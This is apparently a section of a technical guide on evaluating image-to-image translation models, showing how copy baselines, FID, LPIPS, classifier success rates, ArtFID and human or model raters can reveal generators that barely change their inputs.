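A few measurements with existing metrics are enough to catch most generators that copy their input. The first ones use only real images, so an evaluator can take them before anyone trains a translator.

### Scoring the inputs and real target images

The evaluator first computes two FIDs, the copy baseline and the floor, which compares a separate set of real target images with the reference set. Both should use the same number of images, cropping, resizing and file format as the translator's evaluation. The reference set should contain only target images and, as in split FID, none of the originals that the translator changed.

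The share of the gap closed shows where a model lies between the two:

share closed = (FID of copy − FID of model) / (FID of copy − floor)

The share is 0 for a generator that copies its input and 1 for one whose outputs score as well as real target images. A negative share means the outputs score worse than the inputs.

*AGILE* (Ranario, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores beside those of its translators. The researchers wanted to train an object detector to find grapes and flowers in field photographs without labelling them by hand. Computer-drawn plants come with labels, so they translated the drawings into realistic images and kept the labels. They then trained a detector on each set of images and tested it on real photographs. The table gives the detector's average precision (AP), which is 1 for perfect detection, and the share closed, calculated from the paper's FIDs.

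| Training images | Grapes by day, FID | Share closed | AP | Flowers, FID | Share closed | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated drawings | 265.96 | 0% | 0.12 | 175.94 | 0% | 0.11 |
| CycleGAN-turbo | 146.64 | 69% | 0.09 | 154.21 | 23% | 0.33 |
| ControlNet | 140.60 | 72% | 0.09 | 183.53 | −8% | 0.26 |
| CropGAN | 131.18 | 78% | 0.28 | 202.96 | −29% | 0.24 |
| AGILE | 123.08 | 83% | 0.33 | 156.44 | 21% | 0.35 |
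| Real photographs | 92.89 | 100% | 0.51 | 81.93 | 100% | 0.65 |

On grapes, CycleGAN-turbo closed (265.96 − 146.64) / (265.96 − 92.89) = 119.32 / 173.07, or about 69%, of the gap. It clearly did not copy its inputs, yet a detector trained on its images was slightly worse than one trained on the untouched drawings. On a third task, grapes at night, ControlNet closed 70% of the gap, but its detector had an AP of 0.00, the same as for the drawings. The labels mark where the grapes were in the drawing, so a translator that moves or removes them produces realistic images with wrong labels, and the share of the gap closed does not measure this error.

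The flower results show the opposite error. ControlNet and CropGAN scored worse on FID than the untranslated drawings, but detectors trained on their images had more than twice the AP of detectors trained on the drawings. A score worse than the copy baseline is therefore a reason to examine a translation more closely, not proof that it is useless. CropGAN had an advantage because it received a few labelled photographs from the target domain. The two baseline scores are approximate, because Ranario and colleagues computed them from training images, whose number may differ from the number of translations.

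The share closed tends to overstate how much of the change a generator has made, because FID is a squared distance. In the earlier example with a single snout feature, a generator that makes half the change without artefacts lowers FID from 1 to 0.25 and so closes 75% of the gap. In general, if missing change is the only fault and it affects only the averages, the fraction of the change made is

1 − √(1 − share closed)

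A share of 69% would then correspond to about 44% of the change. Artefacts also lower the share, so a reader cannot work out the amount of change from FID alone.

### When the gap is too small, or consists of colour

If the copy baseline is close to the floor, FID cannot measure translation on that benchmark. Suppose copying scores 14, real target images score 12 and a model scores 13. The model has closed half the gap, but a one-point error in its FID could mean that it closed none of the gap or all of it. Yoshai and Shaked resampled their test images 1,000 times and found that PRISM's FID on cat-to-dog translation had a standard deviation of 1.3. With a two-point gap, an error of that size would change the share closed by 65 percentage points.

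Copying the input scored an FID of only 1.1 in Kaneko and Harada's CelebA test, an extreme case. An evaluator who finds that copying scores this well can switch to a separate reference set for each target domain, or to a feature network that responds more strongly to the requested change. If neither better separates copying from successful translation, FID can still reveal damage to the images, but measuring the change requires another metric, such as target accuracy.

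A wide gap can also mislead if most of it comes from something easy to alter, such as colour. Lanzini and Beery (2021) tested for this in *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* by measuring FID at several depths of the Inception network. Their training set of 13,553 photographs from motion-activated wildlife cameras included only 44 of deer, so they added deer drawn by a game engine and used the translator UNIT to make them look more like photographs.

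They computed the distance to real images with 64, 192, 768 and 2,048 features. Features from early in the network respond mainly to colours and edges, while the last ones respond more to whole objects. Distances at different depths have different scales, so Lanzini and Beery divided each by the distance for the untranslated drawings:

remaining fraction = FID(translated, real) / FID(untranslated, real)

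If the floor is zero, the share of the gap closed is 1 minus this fraction. The gap narrowed most at the earliest depth, which has 64 features, both by day and by night.

Other measurements gave similar results. The correlation between the colour distributions of drawn and real deer rose from 0.73 to 0.96 for daytime images. For night images, the researchers compared brightness instead, and the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.96. The texture of the fur barely changed, although that comparison used only small patches from ten real and ten drawn animals.

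Recolouring was still useful for this task. Adding untranslated drawings to the training set, which serves as a copy baseline here too, reduced the error rate on deer by 16% at camera sites the classifier had already seen. Adding translated drawings reduced it by 37%. At new sites the reductions were 36% and 48%, so much of the benefit there came without any translation.

In cat-to-dog translation, the same pattern across depths would suggest that the generator had only recoloured the cat. The early features are also more practical for small test sets, because the covariance of 64 features has only 2,080 distinct values, compared with about 2.1 million for 2,048 features, and so takes far fewer images to estimate.

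### How much each image changed

The next check compares each output with its own input, using LPIPS or DINO similarity. As with the progress score, the average can hide a mixture of copies and full translations. A histogram of the individual distances would show the copies as a separate group near zero.

A near-copy can have an LPIPS above zero, because many translators compress an image and rebuild it even when they edit nothing. *Inverse-and-Edit* (Beletskii, Kuznetsov and Alanov, 2025) describes an editor that changes photographs according to a text description. When the researchers retrained it without the part of the training loss that rewards the requested change, it mostly reconstructed its inputs. Its PSNR was 25.72 decibels and its LPIPS was 0.076, compared with an LPIPS of 0.196 for the full model. An evaluator can find the right threshold for a near-copy by having the translator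 reproduce its input and measuring the difference.

*ICE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image editing, combines two such comparisons into a score for source consistency:

(CLIP similarity + 1 − average pixel difference) / 2

An unchanged image gets the maximum score of 1, as it also does on the nuclei preservation score for tissue. A large LPIPS distance does not prove success either, since blurring a photo of a cat increases its distance from the original without turning the cat into a dog.

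### Whether the output reached the target

Target accuracy, the classifier check that exposed the copying on CelebA, also works for text-guided translation, where it is often called success rate. *Identity-preserving Distillation Sampling by Fixed-Point Iterator* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it to test three methods that turn cats into dogs with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

DDS, the oldest of the three, uses the generator to compute two corrections, one that moves the edited image towards the text "dog" and one that moves the original towards the text "cat". It changes the edited image by the difference between them, which cancels whatever they share. CDS adds a penalty for losing the structure of the original. IDS, the method of Kim and colleagues, first adjusts the noise it adds to the original until the generator can recover that particular cat from the noisy image, then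 computes the difference.

Kim and colleagues counted an output as a success if a classifier's most likely label for it was any breed of dog. The overlap in the table is between the outlines of the cat and the new animal, and it equals 1 when they are identical. The CLIP score measures how well the image matches the requested text.

| Method | Classified as dogs | LPIPS from input | Overlap | CLIP score |
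|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 37.40% | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| CDS | 34.87% | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| DDS | 34.03% | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

All three methods preserve the input well as measured by LPIPS and overlap, and IDS preserves it best. However, the success rates show that the classifier failed to recognise nearly two thirds of the outputs as dogs, so some of the apparent preservation may come from cats that the methods never translated. The CLIP scores differ by only 0.01 and do not reveal this.

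Kim and colleagues reported the success rates to show that IDS still translated images despite its slightly lower CLIP score. The rates support that claim when IDS is compared with the other two methods. But they don't show that IDS translates more often, because its lead over DDS is only about eight images if the test used all 250 cats in the collection.

The table has no success rate for real dogs or for untouched cats, so it is unclear how many of the failures are classifier errors. The classifier might label a partly hidden dog as a blanket. An evaluator can run it on both sets and calculate a share, as with FID. If it labelled 90% of real dogs and 2% of untouched cats as dogs (invented figures), the share for IDS would be (37.4 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 40%.

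Beletskii and colleagues report how unedited photographs score on a different measure of success. They used PIE-Bench, a collection of 700 images with requested edits, and measured the CLIP similarity between the edited part of each image and the requested description. The methods scored between 20.7 and 23.3, and the unedited photographs scored 20.1. GNRi, the weakest method, improved on the unedited photographs by only about one fifth as much as the best method did. Without the unedited score, readers would see only that GNRi reached 89% of the best score.

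A directional CLIP score largely removes this problem by measuring the change instead of the result:

directional score = (E(output) − E(input)) · (E(target text) − E(source text))

where E gives the CLIP features of an image or a text. An unchanged image scores 0, because the first bracket is zero. GNRi scored 0.038, while the method of Beletskii and colleagues scored 0.178 with the same underlying generator. Their training directly maximises this score, however, so part of their lead was to be expected.

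Neither a success rate nor a CLIP score tests whether the output is faithful to the input. The evaluator has to combine the measure of success with a measure of similarity to the input, unless matched correct outputs are available for computing conditional FID.

### Plotting realism against similarity

Yoshai and Shaked plot each method's FID against the similarity between its outputs and inputs. On cat-to-dog translation, a method with high similarity and a high FID has probably changed too little. The plot is easier to read with the copy baseline included, at a similarity of 1, because readers can see how far each method is from it.

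Comparing methods at a single setting each can be unfair, since many have a setting that controls how strongly they change the image. *DuET* (2026) evaluates 35 configurations of one image editor on GIE-Bench, which scores separately whether an edit follows the instruction and whether the rest of the image stays the same. Configurations that followed the instructions better tended to preserve less of the rest of the image, and the unmodified editor was among those with high preservation and low correctness. A fair comparison of two methods therefore requires testing several settings of each and comparing their FID or success rate at equal similarity.

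Training time can have the same effect as a strength setting. On male-to-female faces, Yoshai and Shaked found that versions of PRISM from early in training made modest changes and kept more of the person's identity. Later versions produced faces that looked more like the target photographs but less like the original person. They chose to stop early, and the version they selected had an FID of 90.6, against 114.6 for the next best method. They give no similarity figures for the faces, so readers cannot tell how much identity stopping early preserved.

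*Rethinking the Truly Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* contains a diagram of FID and LPIPS for its translator TUNIT, which takes its target style from a guide image. The diagram links combinations of the two scores to different failures:

| FID | LPIPS from input | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The outputs look like noise |
| Low | High | The outputs have lost the structure of the input |
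| High | Low | The outputs may exploit weaknesses of LPIPS |
| Low | Low | The outputs may not show enough of the guide's appearance |

The example for the third row came from optimising images directly for LPIPS, but copies from a distant source domain would also belong there. When the domains are close, copies belong in the fourth row, where both scores are good. The paper concludes that the two scores can detect several kinds of failed model but cannot measure how well an output reflects the guide, which a classifier or a human has to check.

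### ArtFID and the problem with a single number

Some researchers combine the two scores into one. Wright and Ommer (2022), in *ArtFID*, designed such a score for style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. The formula is

ArtFID = (1 + LPIPS) × (1 + FID)

where LPIPS is the average distance between each photograph and its repainted version, and FID compares the repainted images with the artworks. Lower is better. Without the added ones, an unchanged photograph would have an LPIPS of zero and so a combined score of zero, the best possible.

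Adding 1 to each factor removes that flaw, but copying can still get the better score. Suppose untouched photographs have an FID of 60. Their LPIPS is 0, so they score (1 + 0) × (1 + 60) = 61. A translator that lowers FID to 50 with an LPIPS of 0.25 scores (1 + 0.25) × (1 + 50) = 63.75, which is worse. At that LPIPS, a translator has to bring FID below 61 / 1.25 − 1 = 47.8 to score better than the untouched photographs. The more a task requires the image to change, the more the translator has to improve FID to beat copying.

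The formula also changes one of the rankings in the PRISM study. With Yoshai and Shaked's ordinary FIDs, CUT scores 1.09 × 57.1 = 62.2 on breast tissue and PRISM scores 1.21 × 52.8 = 63.9, so CUT ranks ahead even though PRISM has the lower FID. On cats, PRISM stays far ahead, at 109.1 against 189.4. The penalty for changing the image affects the ranking most when the FIDs are close, which is also when under-translation is hardest to detect.

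Wright and Ommer tested their score, ArtFID, against human preferences. They compared 13 style transfer methods and asked paid participants to choose between pairs of results. The ArtFID ranking had a correlation of 0.934 with the human ranking. On a version of ArtFID corrected for sample size, the methods scored from about 9 to 25. Adding the score's two parts instead of multiplying them hardly changed the ranking.

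That success depended on the feature network. Wright and Ommer trained their own Inception network on about 250,000 artworks, labelled by artist and period. When they used the usual ImageNet features instead, the correlation fell to 0.302. *CoCoDiff* (2026), a style transfer method, still uses ArtFID but describes the network only as Inception-v3, so readers should check which weights produced a published score. All 13 methods were also real attempts at style transfer, and Wright and Ommer's results have no row for untouched photographs, so the correlation does not show how ArtFID would score a method that copies its input.

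### Asking people three separate questions

Human raters can judge realism, target and correspondence, but only if they see the input and answer a separate question about each. If they are asked only which image is "best", each rater has to decide how to weigh the three.

In a study described in *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025), raters saw the input and chose the image that better matched the instruction "while preserving the details" of the input. Raters therefore had to judge both the edit and the preservation of the input in a single vote. If one output were an unchanged photograph and the other had the requested edit but a damaged background, a vote for either would be hard to interpret.

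Kim and colleagues showed 47 participants 35 sets of images each and asked separately which of five methods best matched the text, best preserved the original's structure and produced the best edit. IDS won on all three questions. DDS received more votes than CDS for matching the text (20.30% against 17.02%) but fewer for preserving structure (10.82% against 16.72%). The two were nearly equal on edit quality (16.23% for DDS and 17.08% for CDS), so a single overall vote would have hidden the difference.

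Choosing the best of five does not show whether the winner succeeded. Wright and Ommer preferred pairs for a different reason, citing psychological evidence that people judge less well when they face several alternatives at once. They ran 80 comparisons for each of the 78 pairs of methods and had five participants judge each comparison, for a total of 31,200 judgments at $0.03 each. They then scored the methods with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a method with score a beats one with score b with probability a / (a + b). The most popular method scored 0.105 and the least popular 0.050, so the model predicts that the first would win about 68% of comparisons between the two.

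Beletskii and colleagues asked raters to compare two results at a time and answer separate questions about them. Raters saw the source image, its description, the requested edit and the two results in random order. They chose which result they preferred overall, which matched the request better and which preserved the source better, with ties allowed. Two people judged each of the 200 comparisons, and an expert settled disagreements. The new method scored 78.8% on preservation but only 58.5% on matching the request, where 50% means the two methods did equally well.

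When raters compared two edits on how well they met the request, most answers were ties. Beletskii and colleagues explain that raters decide whether the edit is present, not how strong it is, so they rate two adequate edits as equal. They would also rate two failed edits as equal, so a yes-or-no question about each output, such as "Does this image show a dog?", is better than a comparison for detecting under-translation.

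Mixing in a few control images shows whether the questions work. Raters who understand them should answer roughly as follows:

| Control image | Looks real | Shows the target | Corresponds to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untouched input | Yes | No | Yes |
| An unrelated real target image | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row applies the copy baseline to human raters. If many raters say that an untouched cat image shows a dog, or that an untouched frozen section looks like a permanent one, their answers cannot reveal under-translation.

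A language model that can read images is a cheaper judge, and separate scores help there too. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, the judge receives the source images, the instruction, the output and a checklist written before scoring. It gives separate scores for reaching the goal, preserving the rest and visual quality. If the instruction is to turn both boots and an ornament into silver, changing only the boots counts as an unmet goal, however good the picture looks. Averaging these scores could hide a failure to make the requested change. On a scale from 0 to 5, an unchanged image might receive 0 for the goal and 5 for each of the other two, for an average of 3.3.

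The question about correspondence needs its own control when raters find it hard to recognise the subject. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) reports a study of edited retinal photographs in which readers judged whether two images showed the same eye, with pairs of real photographs for comparison. For two editing methods, the readers did about as well on edited pairs as on real ones. For SDEdit, with the settings that gave the most successful edits, they more often thought the images showed different eyes. Weaker settings preserved the eye's identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. An evaluator who corrects for under-translation should therefore also check that the stronger edit still shows the same patient.
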